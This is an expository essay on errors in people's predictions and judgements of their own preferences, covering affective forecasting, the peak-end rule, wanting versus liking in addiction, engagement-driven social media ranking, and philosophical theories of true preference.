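In a study of exam grades, students who got a lower grade than they expected had predicted a general happiness of 4.42 out of 9 but then reported 6.36, an error of 1.94 points. The error was only 0.63 points in another group, who first answered two extra questions about how they would feel about the grade and whether it would affect their overall mood. The extra questions may have clarified what students were being asked to predict, but they may also have led students to consider that a bad grade might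 not spoil their week. When Levine and colleagues repeated the forecasts and asked students how they had understood the question, the extra questions made the forecasts less extreme by 1.46 points. Only about 0.14 of that came from the measured change in interpretation. Unless that measure was very crude, misreading the question explains only a small part of the improvement.

The researchers also combined the results of 84 earlier studies covering 9,870 participants. They expressed the gap between forecast and experience in standard deviations, where 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large.

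| What researchers asked people about | When they asked | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings in general | After a delay | 0.80 |
| Feelings in general | Immediately | 0.16 |
| Feelings about the event | After a delay | 0.37 |
| Feelings about the event | Immediately | −0.01 |

Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013). The impact bias is their name for overestimating how strongly, or for how long, an event will affect one's feelings. They objected that the analysis left out studies that contradicted it, misclassified others, and pooled ordinary conditions with ones that earlier researchers had designed to shrink the error. Leaving out the error-shrinking conditions raised the delayed estimate for feelings about the event from 0.37 to 0.53. After recoding several studies, they put the immediate estimate at 0.50, or 0.35 without the most controversial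 studies.

*Like Schrödinger’s Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2013) replied that the critics had recoded studies selectively, and that general questions after a delay still produced the largest errors, whichever set of figures was used. The journal published a correction to *Accuracy and artifact*, though Levine and colleagues still used the estimates of 0.37 and −0.01 in this reply.

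Levine and colleagues tested a disputed point, whether a two-minute pause counts as a delay, using a newspaper story about a child's death. People who had seen only a summary predicted that the full story would make them feel bad at a level of 4.92 out of 9. Those who read the story gave an average rating of 4.33 immediately afterwards, while other readers gave 2.93 after watching a neutral video for two minutes, so even a very short delay matters. People may also overestimate how bad they will feel immediately after reading, since the 0.59-point gap between the predicted and immediate ratings was statistically significant before correction for multiple comparisons, though not after.

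Both sides agree that people overestimate how much an event will change their general mood later on. They disagree about whether people also misjudge how strongly they will feel when they think about the event. For many decisions, the first error matters more. For example, someone who gives up every weekend for six years to avoid being denied tenure is trying to avoid a worse life, not just bad moments when the subject comes up.

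Individual errors can also cancel out in an average. In the exam study, students as a group predicted their feelings about their grades almost perfectly, but the correlation between students' forecasts and their later feelings was only 0.31, partly because "lower than expected" covered everything from a slight disappointment to a fail. A meta-analysis of 16 studies, cited by Levine and colleagues, found an average correlation of 0.28. A person's forecast therefore only weakly predicts how she will feel compared with other people.

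### Remembering the worst moment and the last

People who have already had an experience can remember it instead of imagining it, but memory can also mislead them. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues asked 32 male students to keep one hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In another trial, each student kept his other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then left it there for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to about 15°C. The extra 30 seconds still hurt, but less. On a dial from 0 to 14, average discomfort was about 8.4 at the 60-second mark in both trials, and it fell by 2.65 during the extra time.

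The students expected a third trial and could choose which of the first two to repeat. Twenty-two of the 32 chose the longer one, as did 24 of 37 in another version without the dial. With samples this small, the true majority could be slight. But even a 50-50 split would be surprising, because students who wanted as little pain as possible would never have chosen the longer trial.

Kahneman and colleagues explain the choice with what psychologists call the peak-end rule:

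remembered pain = w × pain at the worst moment + (1 − w) × pain at the last moment

An earlier study by Carol Varey and Kahneman illustrates the rule. They showed people several series of discomfort ratings that someone else had supposedly given every five minutes during an unpleasant experience. One series was 2, 5, 8, and another was 2, 5, 8, 4. The table gives the score for each, with w set to one half.

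| Ratings | Rating × minutes, added up | Average rating | Peak-end score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 8 | 75 | 5.00 | (8 + 8) / 2 = 8 |
| 2, 5, 8, 4 | 95 | 4.75 | (8 + 4) / 2 = 6 |

The second series has five more minutes of discomfort, but people judged it much less unpleasant. Under the rule, extra pain at the end of an episode improves the memory if it is milder than the pain at which the episode would otherwise have ended. Someone who averaged all the ratings would also prefer the longer series, but only slightly. Across all the series in the study, the average of the worst and last ratings explained 94% of the variation in people's judgements, and the length of the episode explained only another 3%.

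The formula leaves out how long an experience lasts. Psychologists use the term "duration neglect" for people's failure to take this into account. On average, the students in the cold-water experiment judged correctly which trial had lasted longer, but that judgement had a correlation of only 0.16 with their choice. One student, after comparing the two durations, muttered that his choice "doesn't seem to make much sense".

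Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman found the same pattern in patients having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. The patients rated their pain every minute. Their overall evaluations, both straight afterwards and a month later, depended mainly on the worst and last moments. The examinations lasted between 4 and 69 minutes, and length had no significant effect. The researchers had not assigned patients to long or gentle endings, so other differences between the examinations could have influenced their memories. A later experiment addressed this by dividing 682 patients into two groups and giving one a longer procedure with a period of milder discomfort at the end, as Coglode's *Peak-End Rule* describes. That group tended to remember the examination as less unpleasant.

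The peak-end effect extends well beyond pain. In *All’s well that ends (and peaks) well?*, Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) combined the available studies and found a large effect under all the conditions they examined. It was stronger than the effects of duration, the first moment or the least intense moment. A large effect doesn't prove that people ignore the rest of an experience, because one with a terrible peak and a terrible end was probably bad throughout.

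The wording of questions may also exaggerate duration neglect. In 2000, Dan Ariely and George Loewenstein argued that people asked to rate a past experience assume the researcher wants something like an average, which shouldn't depend on how long the experience lasted. People paid more attention to duration when the context made that interpretation less natural. This is a good objection to studies that rely on ratings, but it is weaker against the cold-water experiment, because the students were choosing what would happen to their own hands.

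### Whether choosing more pain is a mistake

Kahneman and colleagues argue that choosing the longer trial is an error, because it consisted of the shorter trial plus an extra painful stretch, which can only make an episode worse. On average, the students also wrongly said that the longer trial had caused less discomfort overall and that its coldest moment had been less cold.

One defence of the students' choice is that a memory can last much longer than the pain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a milder ending to a medical examination adds 3 units of pain but makes the memory half a unit less unpleasant each time the patient recalls it. If she recalls it more than six times, she is better off overall. She may benefit far more if the milder memory persuades her to come back for an examination that finds a cancer early. These would be good reasons to accept the extra pain, but there is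 no sign that the students had them in mind, since none of them mentioned any advantage that made the extra pain worthwhile.

Another defence is that pain may be more bearable when it is easing than the dial readings suggest. The students said the longer trial was easier to cope with, and people may care about how pain changes during an experience as well as how much of it there is. Kahneman and colleagues doubt this. They believe that a student whose hand had been in the water for 60 seconds would accept a dry towel if offered one, even if he had just chosen the longer trial. They didn't test this, but it would be a good test because a student who truly valued a gentle ending would refuse the towel.

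The students probably made an error, because they seem to have chosen the longer trial out of a false belief about which one hurt more. A patient who knows about the extra pain and wants the better memory anyway is not making an error. It is harder to judge the choice of a patient who has had both versions of a procedure and prefers the longer one. She would probably have refused the extra pain if her doctor had only described the two versions to her. Experience normally makes a preference better informed, but here it also left her with a distorted memory. Comparing what she expects with what she later remembers would not reveal the problem, because she expects to mind the longer version less and will probably remember it that way. A doctor could show her the pain ratings she gave during each procedure and ask her again which one she prefers.

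### Which errors are large

The Happier Lives Institute's review *Affective forecasting* concludes that people predict very accurately whether something will make them feel good or bad. Their forecasts of how they will feel in the first moments after an event are also fairly good, with errors ranging from zero to about half a standard deviation, depending on whose coding of the studies one accepts. In the studies by Gilbert and colleagues, the errors about good events were also small.

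People overestimate later changes in their general mood by about 0.8 standard deviations, which is a large error, though researchers still dispute how much of it comes from the wording of the question. Dore et al. (2016) note that psychologists have studied what makes forecasts accurate far less than what makes them inaccurate, so the best-known results may make forecasts look worse than they are. Duration neglect is also large, at least for episodes that last minutes or an hour, but that doesn't justify assuming that people are equally indifferent to whether an illness lasts one year or ten. Projection bias grows with the difference between a person's present and future states, so it has no single size.

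A large error in predicting feelings doesn't always lead to a bad choice. Someone who expects every disappointment to hurt twice as much as it will can still tell which of two disappointments is worse. But she will spend too much money or time, or take too much risk, to avoid one. Duration neglect is more harmful to choices because it can make the worse option seem better.

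## When wanting, liking and endorsing come apart

A person can accurately predict and remember an experience and still pursue it more than its pleasure justifies. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson think this happens because one brain system drives pursuit of a reward and another produces the pleasure of getting it. They put "wanting" and "liking" in quotation marks when they mean the output of these systems, which need not be conscious. "Wanting" in this sense is the pull of a reward, or of a cue for it such as the smell of coffee, while wanting in the ordinary sense means having a goal one could state.

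### Rats that like sugar but won't seek it

In the 1980s, most researchers believed that dopamine produced pleasure. If it did, an animal without dopamine should stop enjoying food. To test this, researchers needed a sign of enjoyment that didn't depend on the animal choosing to eat. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, so an experimenter can put a solution directly into a rat's mouth and count its reactions.

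*Taste reactivity analysis of 6-hydroxydopamine-induced aphagia* (1989) reported that rats given a toxin that destroys dopamine neurons stopped eating, but their reactions to tastes hardly changed. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, Berridge and Robinson (1998) tested rats that had lost up to 99% of the dopamine in two brain regions. Such rats can still walk, chew and swallow, but they starve next to food unless someone feeds them. They reacted normally to sugar and to bitter quinine. The tranquilliser diazepam made them react more positively to sweetness, as it does in healthy rats, so their reactions could still change.

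The rats also learned to dislike a sweet taste after aversion training. This suggests that the brain can learn some new values with almost no dopamine, even though dopamine is linked to prediction errors.

Raising dopamine increases pursuit. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* reports an experiment in which amphetamine strengthened rats' responses to cues for sugar without making them "like" the sugar more. Other chemicals do increase "liking". *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* reports that rats showed more positive reactions to sugar after researchers injected a small area of the brain with drugs that act on opioid and orexin receptors.

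The most extreme case of wanting without liking involved a metal rod that gave rats mild electric shocks. Rats normally avoid such a rod after touching it once or twice. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reports that when experimenters stimulated part of the amygdala, a region that can activate the "wanting" system, each time a rat encountered the rod, the rats touched it repeatedly and climbed over a barrier to reach it. When experimenters paired the same stimulation with either sugar or cocaine, rats pursued that reward and ignored the other.

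### Addiction as misvaluation

Robinson and Berridge's theory of addiction starts from the fact that repeated, intermittent drug use makes some people's dopamine systems more reactive. The change can last for years after they stop. Because dopamine drives "wanting" and not "liking", cues for the drug pull harder while the drug itself gives no more pleasure than before. The strength of an urge depends on what the person has learned to associate with the cue and on the current state of the dopamine system, which suggests a simple formula:

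pull of a cue = learned value of the reward × current reactivity

Suppose an evening's drinking is worth 6 points to a woman and an evening at home is worth 8. With a reactivity of 1, she stays at home. After years of heavy drinking, the sight of a bar raises her reactivity to 2, which doubles the pull of drinking to 12. She goes in and gets the 6 points of enjoyment she expected. By morning her reactivity is back to 1, and she sincerely resolves not to do it again. The sight of the bar doubled her decision utility for drinking but left her experienced utility unchanged. Better information about drinking would not have helped, because she already knew what it would be like.

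Some of the best evidence in humans comes from Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine neurons. Patients rate sugar and milkshakes as highly as other people do, even when they have become apathetic about such rewards. Unmedicated patients are less likely than other people to develop addictions. But Robinson and Berridge report that up to 45% of patients taking drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors directly may develop strong new urges, which sometimes lead to compulsive gambling, shopping or eating. Some patients crave far more of their medication than their doctors prescribe, though they don't necessarily like it more than other patients do.

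People can also work for a drug without noticing any effect from it. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said both buttons were worthless and that they were pressing them equally often, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed an alcohol disorder wanted alcohol more over time, while their liking for it stayed high and stable. *Solving the Global Opioid Crisis* describes a similar pattern in a study of 749 people by File and colleagues, which covered various drugs and activities, including gambling and gaming. Wanting rose with the severity of problem use, while liking changed little. People with an addiction may therefore enjoy the drug as much as they ever did but want it more.

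Sensitisation doesn't explain all drug use. Only 25% to 40% of people who try heroin become addicted, and many people take drugs for company or to relieve distress. An older theory is that the misery of withdrawal is the main cause of addiction. If so, an addict who expects the next dose to bring relief is correct, even if the habit is ruining her life. Robinson and Berridge reply that withdrawal usually fades within weeks, while people can relapse months or years later.

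Other critics argue that taking a drug is always a choice, since addicts often resist their urges or respond to incentives. But someone who resists strong urges nearly every time can still relapse. If a recovering addict has five urges a day and has a 98% chance of resisting each one, her chance of resisting all 150 in a month is only about 5%.

### Disputes about the rats

Researchers disagree about what dopamine does, partly because they measure pleasure differently. Rats drink sugar water in bursts of licks, and the bursts get shorter if the experimenter dilutes the sugar. *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy* points out that drugs that block dopamine receptors also shorten the bursts, as if the sugar had become less pleasant. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* defends using rats' facial reactions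 to measure pleasure, because licking also depends on motivation: a rat has to approach the spout and choose to drink. This is reasonable, but a rat's face might also react to sugar without the rat feeling much. People's own ratings therefore matter, and they support Berridge and Robinson. Drugs that block dopamine reduce people's reported desire for more food or cocaine but not their reported enjoyment.

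Dopamine may also affect how much effort a reward seems worth, rather than how attractive it is. *Putting desire on a budget* cites experiments in which changing rats' dopamine function did not change which of two foods they preferred when neither required work. When the preferred food required work, more dopamine made them work harder for it. On either account, an animal can pursue a reward more without enjoying it more.

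It is less clear how often wanting and liking diverge outside addiction and the laboratory. According to *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, wanting normally follows the value of the reward, and the exceptions often involve artificial interference with dopamine. For example, when rats' bodies need salt, their "wanting" and "liking" for it rise together. The theory is therefore stronger evidence about addiction than about everyday decisions, such as choosing between two restaurants.

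### Wishing not to want

Even someone whose wanting and liking match may not endorse what he wants. Dana's brother Leo watches short videos in bed. He feels a pull whenever he sees his phone, and he enjoys the videos, but he wishes he didn't want to watch them.

His wish may be a judgement about how he will feel. If an hour of videos makes him slightly happier that night and much more tired the next day, his total experienced utility falls, and he could discover this by recording his mood. But he may instead want to become a serious pianist, and prefer to practise even if it made him no happier. In that case his mood ratings could all favour the videos without giving him a reason to change his mind.

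A person can also like and endorse an activity without "wanting" it. Leo enjoys running once he has started and is glad to be someone who runs, but he feels no urge to put his shoes on. An observer who saw only his behaviour would conclude that he cares about videos and not about running.

### A third of social media use

Economists have tried to measure how much of people's phone use is like Leo's. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song ran a randomised experiment that let some people set limits on their own future screen time. Someone who expected to use her phone as much as she wanted would have no reason to set a limit. The limits substantially reduced use, which suggests that people expected to use their phones more than they wanted to. The researchers also temporarily paid participants to use social media less. Their use stayed lower after the payments ended, so social media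 use seems to be partly a habit.

Allcott and colleagues then fitted an economic model to the results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. At that rate, someone who spends 100 minutes a day on social media would spend about 69 without those problems. The figure doesn't mean that 31% of users are addicted, and it depends on the model's assumptions, including those about what people would do with perfect self-control.

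The participants were only partly aware of their self-control problems and paid too little attention to how current use would strengthen their habit. People like this might set looser limits than they need. According to *Hooked on your smartphone?*, a summary from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), participants also reported losing less sleep and using their phones less to procrastinate or escape anxiety. This suggests the limits helped, though people who have just tried to cut down may be inclined to say it worked.

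### A trap without a mistake

Leo could also be unhappy with social media without lacking self-control. If everyone else at his university uses an app to arrange parties, leaving it would cut him off from his friends. He may sensibly stay on the app while wishing it didn't exist.

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) studied college students who used TikTok and Instagram, and whose answers had real consequences for them. The students wanted payment to quit a platform alone, so the usual economic measure implies that the platform benefits them. But that measure assumes everyone else will keep using it. When the researchers also counted the harm that the platforms do to people who don't use them, the overall benefit became negative. On average, users would have paid for everyone to quit together.

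The two answers are consistent, as a table of invented values for Leo shows.

| Situation | Value to Leo |
|---|---|
| Everyone uses the app, including Leo | 10 |
| Everyone uses the app except Leo | −20 |
| Nobody uses the app | 15 |

Leo would need 30 points to quit alone, but he would give up as many as 5 for everyone to quit. If every student has the same values, each is right to stay, even though all would be better off without the app. Nobody's evaluator has made an error, since the students' choices correctly reveal which of the available options they prefer. But no student can choose a university without the app.

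Leo's response to a limit that applies only to him could help distinguish the two problems. If he lacks self-control, he should welcome it. If he is only trapped, he should refuse it but support a rule that applied to everyone. He may have both problems, in which case the limit would cut the hours he spends alone in bed with his phone, but he would still need the app to see his friends.

The experiment can't show that the students' evaluations were correct. To value a platform's disappearance, they had to predict life in a world without it, which few of them had known as adults. Focalism may have led them to overestimate how different life would be.

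### Why more engagement can mean less value

A social media company can see what people click on and how long they stay, but it usually can't see whether they are glad they stayed. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare the company to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of chips. The host kindly refills it, though the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

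In their model, an impulsive system and a slower, forward-looking system share control of the user. The impulsive system responds only to the current item, and if the item appeals to it, the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the slower system decides whether to stay. The model has four quantities:

- v is the average value of an item to the slower system while it is still interested.
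- W is the value of the time each item takes, if the user spent it on something else.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the slower system still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive system. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A visit has two phases. The user first views items she values, which lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average. After she has had enough, she keeps going until an item fails to hook the impulsive system, which takes another p/(1 − p) items on average. Those extra items are worth nothing to her and cost her W each. Therefore

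items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The slower system stays away from the platform if the net value would be negative. The table shows what happens when v is 1.5 and W is 1.

| Content | q | p | Items viewed | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.93 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| More moreish | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
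| As moreish as she will tolerate | 0.90 | 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| More moreish still | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

The company sees visits grow from 10 items to 14 whether it has improved the content or made it harder to stop watching. Improving the content raises the user's net value from 5 to 7, but making it harder to stop lowers that value to 1. If the company keeps increasing moreishness because engagement keeps rising, the user eventually quits without warning. A company that wanted to please its users could make the same mistake, as could the developer of a chatbot whose users enjoy flattery.

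Moreishness is not always bad, because gripping content may also be more valuable. If v rises by 0.04 for every 0.1 increase in p, the user's net value peaks at 6, when p is 0.5 and she views 11 items. Engagement peaks when p is about 0.9, where she views nearly 19 items but gets no net value from them.

In the model, users are fully aware of their self-control problems, so they never make a visit they expect to be bad for them. Real users may be worse off than the model implies, because people in the digital addiction experiment were only partly aware of these problems. Some of them might keep returning to a platform after it had begun to do them more harm than good.

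### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared engagement with preferences on Twitter. In February 2023, they recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of them, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts each person followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicting whether the user would reply, share, linger or engage in other ways. The researchers mixed the two sets and asked participants about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see others like it.

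Participants judged that the algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than the latest tweets (by 0.47 standard deviations) and were more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents (both by 0.24). Participants felt angrier after reading the algorithm's tweets (by 0.27), but also slightly happier (by 0.12).

Participants slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, so ranking by engagement did not generally give people things they said they didn't want. But they wanted the political tweets that the algorithm chose less than the political tweets among the latest ones, by a small margin of 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform when the algorithm ranked their tweets, but measuring time spent would not have revealed this preference.

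Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the ten tweets that each person most wanted to see, out of the roughly 20 the study showed them. It contained less anger, less partisan content, fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents and less hostility towards the reader's own side than the algorithm's feed, but about as much hostility towards the other side. The feed people chose was more pleasant partly because they heard less from people who disagreed with them. However, the algorithm had picked half of the tweets they chose from, and there may have been few polite tweets from opponents among them. A larger selection might have given a different result.

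### Stated preferences can be wrong too

People may tell researchers what sounds respectable. A man who asks for more climate news and less celebrity gossip may be describing how he wants others to see him. If a platform then gave him only climate news and he got bored, his clicks on gossip would have been the better guide to what he wanted.

The Twitter results are some evidence against a simple version of this objection. If the participants had been trying to look fair-minded, they should have rejected tweets that attacked their opponents, but their preferred feed contained about as many of these as the algorithm's. However, attacking the other side may seem respectable to people who think it deserves it. The participants also answered questions about some 20 tweets in a row, so many of their answers were probably quick reactions and not necessarily more considered than clicks.

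Preferences are harder to fake when people have to live with the results of expressing them. In the digital addiction experiment, people accepted limits on their own phones, and the students in the TikTok and Instagram study knew that their answers could have real consequences. A platform could test the man's request in a similar way by offering to hide celebrity gossip from him for a month. If he turned the filter off on the second day, that would suggest that his request was insincere or that he had given in to temptation. If he could turn it off only after a day's delay, and still did so, temptation would be a less likely explanation.

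But keeping the filter would not prove that he endorsed it. Kleinberg and colleagues assume in their model, rather than show, that the slower system's preferences are the person's real ones. The man's parents may have taught him that all light reading is a waste of time. He might keep the filter for years out of guilt, then decide that his parents were wrong and that he had been right to enjoy the gossip.

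## Whether there is a true preference to be wrong about

If that man stops feeling guilty and goes back to gossiping, he may have discovered what he wanted all along or started to want something else. He was mistaken before only if there was already a fact about what he wanted. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what such a fact would consist of, and some doubt that it exists.

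### When the score is the preference

Economists have traditionally defined preferences by choices. According to the theory of revealed preference, a person prefers A to B if she chooses A when she could have had B. If her choices are consistent, an economist can give each option a number, called its utility, so that she always picks the option with the highest number. The numbers only summarise her choices, so she can't be wrong about them. She can still contradict herself, for example by choosing A over B, B over C and C over A.

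By this definition, Leo prefers short videos to the piano, whatever he says. But his choices alone don't establish that preference. Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, cites the philosopher Johanna Thoma's argument that revealed preference theory has to assume what a person sees as her options. If Leo picks up his phone without thinking of the piano, he hasn't chosen between the two. Choices alone also can't separate what someone values from what she expects, as Dana's two descriptions of the same job showed.

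A proposal from AI alignment research looks for the preference inside the brain. It identifies a person's preference for an outcome with her critic's estimate of the rewards the outcome will bring, with later rewards counting for less:

value = r₁ + γ × r₂ + γ² × r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after that, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures patience. On this proposal, the critic can assign value even to abstract ideas, and if someone says she values freedom, the thought of freedom triggers a release of dopamine in her brain.

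Some evidence supports a critic with such a wide range. Monkeys' dopamine neurons respond when the animals are about to learn the size of a coming drink, even though knowing won't get them more water. Brain scans show similar activity when people receive money and when they receive social approval. Nobody has recorded the dopamine response to an idea like freedom, and the researcher who made the proposal accepts that this part is an extrapolation.

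A critic that rewarded thoughts might leave people content to daydream. The reply is that the critic can learn which thoughts lead nowhere. Rodents that have learned to expect food after a red light can also learn that no food comes when a blue light accompanies it. Similarly, a person who spends the afternoon imagining dinner is still hungry by the evening, and the critic can learn from that. This correction should work well for food but less well for freedom, because someone can enjoy a political theory for years without a clear disappointment. One person who criticized the proposal worried about groups, such as cults, whose members reward each other with approval for shared beliefs. Such a group may keep doing this until its beliefs threaten its members' survival.

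Another objector pointed out that heroin would greatly excite his reward system, yet he doesn't prefer it. A lifetime of experience has given him habits of thought that keep him away from the drug, and someone who examined only his reward circuitry would miss them. The researcher replied that the brain's critic trained those habits and also scores whatever consequences a person foresees, including a life of stealing to pay for the next dose.

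Suppose heroin gives a reward of 10 now and minus 3 at each of the next ten steps. The value of taking it is about minus 7.6 if γ is 0.9 and about 7 if γ is 0.5. Someone who ignores the consequences scores it at 10. Even if the critic's score is the person's preference, that 10 is an error, because the critic is supposed to predict future rewards and has left out the ten later ones. But the impatient person's 7 is correct, because γ, which represents patience, is part of the formula. An addict whose brain had changed so that heroin really brought the most reward would also be correct to pursue it. Many addicts would disagree, and it is hard to see why the reward system's score should count for more than their own judgment. The man who raised the heroin example granted that the critic's score is a fair estimate of how good something seems to a person at that moment.

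### What a better-informed self would want

Many philosophers think a person's good depends on what she would want if she knew more. In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) identifies a person's good with what a fully informed and rational version of her would want her actual self to want, rather than what that version would want for herself. A Dana who knew everything about her back would have no use for a scan, but she would want the real Dana to have one. Philosophers call this better-informed self an ideal adviser.

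Ideal-adviser theories belong to a wider family, discussed in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989), that explains value through people's tendency to take a favourable attitude to something under suitable conditions. Michael Smith thinks these theories can solve a puzzle about moral judgements. "I ought to return this wallet" seems to express a belief, and anyone who sincerely thinks it normally has some desire to return the wallet. Yet beliefs and desires are separate states. A man can know that etiquette requires him to answer a letter in the third person, for example, without caring about it. The puzzle is why moral beliefs normally come with a desire.

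If the judgement is a belief about what one would want under suitable conditions, its connection to desire is less mysterious. Someone who held the belief but felt no desire would be inconsistent. Smith allows that this happens, for instance when people are too depressed or exhausted to pursue what they think is good, but he counts it as a failure of rationality. A theory of this kind would allow Dana to be wrong about her good and also explain why finding out would move her.

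In *Dispositional theories of value*, a reprint of his part of the symposium, Lewis (1999) proposes that something is a value exactly when we would tend to value it under ideal conditions. He then has to explain what valuing is, what can be valued, which conditions are ideal, who "we" are, and whether the two sides of the definition match by necessity. For Lewis, to value something is to want to want it, and the ideal condition is to imagine it as fully as possible. A smoker who craves cigarettes but wishes he didn't therefore doesn't value smoking. People can be wrong about their values because they have imagined something badly or not at all. Lewis admits that his theory comes uncomfortably close to implying that different things would have been good if people had been disposed to value them.

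Wanting to want something may also be a worse guide to what a person wants than it seems. In *Valence & Normativity*, an essay about how the brain scores thoughts, Steve Byrnes considers a smoker who announces that he is going to quit. At that moment he is mostly thinking about the announcement and how the listener will take it, and hardly at all about next week's cravings. People therefore tend to say they value what sounds good, even when they are completely sincere.

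### Can anyone know every life she might lead?

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the ideal adviser is unworkable. To compare Dana's possible lives, the adviser must know what each would be like, and the adviser would have to live some experiences because they can't be learned from a description.

If the adviser lives the lives one after another and remembers them all, her memories change how she experiences the later ones. Part of the contentment of someone who has never left her village may come from not knowing what else there is, and an adviser who remembers twenty years in Paris can't share it. The order could matter too, and the theory gives no way to choose among the 3,628,800 possible orders of ten lives. If the adviser instead forgets each life before she starts the next, she can live it as Dana would. But then each judgement comes from someone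 who knows only one life, and the judgements may conflict. Restoring all her memories at the end doesn't solve this, because she still needs a standpoint from which to weigh them. Sobel suspects that the limits an adviser lacks are part of what allows people to value things as they do. He raises the possibility that someone who had known far better lives would think Dana's life so poor that Dana would be better off dead.

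Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, questions the same "bird's-eye" ideal, a single standpoint that takes in all of one's possible lives. According to a review by Norlin (1995), Rosati holds that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. A version of Dana who had experienced a hundred lives could care about different things than Dana does, and Dana might then reasonably ask why she should take that adviser's advice.

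Rosati also argues that the theory ties a person too closely to her present motives. Leo's motives favour the phone, but he has an ideal of himself as a pianist, and he may want to know whether to become someone with different motives. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that ideals are among a person's motives, so an adviser who starts from Leo's motives starts with his ideal as well. Beaulieu also welcomes the changes that information brings, since people would not need an adviser if knowing more never changed what they wanted. This is a good answer when the information corrects a mistake, but it is weaker when the experience works more like a conversion, as it did for the cult recruit whose new friends reshaped his judgement.

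The philosopher David Enoch has asked why the conditions need to be ideal. People check a watch's battery because the watch is meant to track the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch displayed, a flat battery couldn't make the watch wrong. Similarly, it makes sense to improve a person's judgement if it tracks an independent fact about what is good for her. But on most ideal-adviser theories there is no such fact, because the improved judgement is what makes something good for her.

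Defenders can respond that the adviser need not rank every pair of lives. Suppose there are many well-informed Danas, who learned about the possibilities in different orders and have different gaps in their knowledge. If some prefer the hospital and others the drug company, perhaps neither is better for the real Dana. But if all of them want her to protect her back, she was wrong to treat the drive as a detail. An evaluation can therefore be wrong even if many comparisons have no correct answer. This reply doesn't answer Enoch, but it avoids the worst of Sobel's objections, which apply mainly to an adviser who knows everything and never errs.

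### Preferences that depend on the question

An ideal adviser improves on preferences a person already has. But psychologists have found that people sometimes seem to form a preference only when asked for it, and form a different one if the question changes.

In the best-known experiments, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets worth about the same on average. One bet was very likely to pay a modest prize, and the other had a small chance of a much larger prize. Many people chose the likely bet when asked which they would rather play, but put a higher price on the long shot when asked to value each bet separately.

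| Bet | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout | Her price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely bet (she chooses this) | 95% | €10 | €9.50 | €9 |
| Long shot | 30% | €32 | €9.60 | €13 |

If this woman is willing to trade at her own prices, she will lose money. A dealer sells her the long shot for €13. He then offers to swap it for the likely bet, and she agrees because she would rather play that one. Finally, he buys the likely bet back for €9. She again has no bets, and she has €4 less than when she started.

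Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that the two questions draw attention to different things. When people choose, they pay most attention to the chance of winning. When they set a price, they start from the prize and don't adjust far enough for the chance of getting nothing. The researchers found the same pattern among gamblers playing with their own money in a Las Vegas casino, so carelessness about imaginary money is not the whole explanation.

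Asking the woman a third question wouldn't settle which answer gives her true preference, because her third answer might also depend on how the question was worded. She could look at both answers and decide to lower her price for the long shot, but she could equally decide that she had been too timid when she chose.

Petter Johansson and Lars Hall showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. People didn't notice most of the swaps, an effect Johansson and Hall call choice blindness. They gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made, and some mentioned features that only the rejected face had. In later work, people who had been given the face they rejected tended to choose it when they saw the pair again.

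This is better evidence about reasons than about preferences. A participant may have had a slight preference when he chose and then forgotten which face it was for. He may also have found the two faces about equally attractive, so the choice mattered little to him. But the results are a problem for anyone who hopes to find a person's real preferences by asking her to reflect on her reasons, because reflecting may give her a preference she didn't have before.

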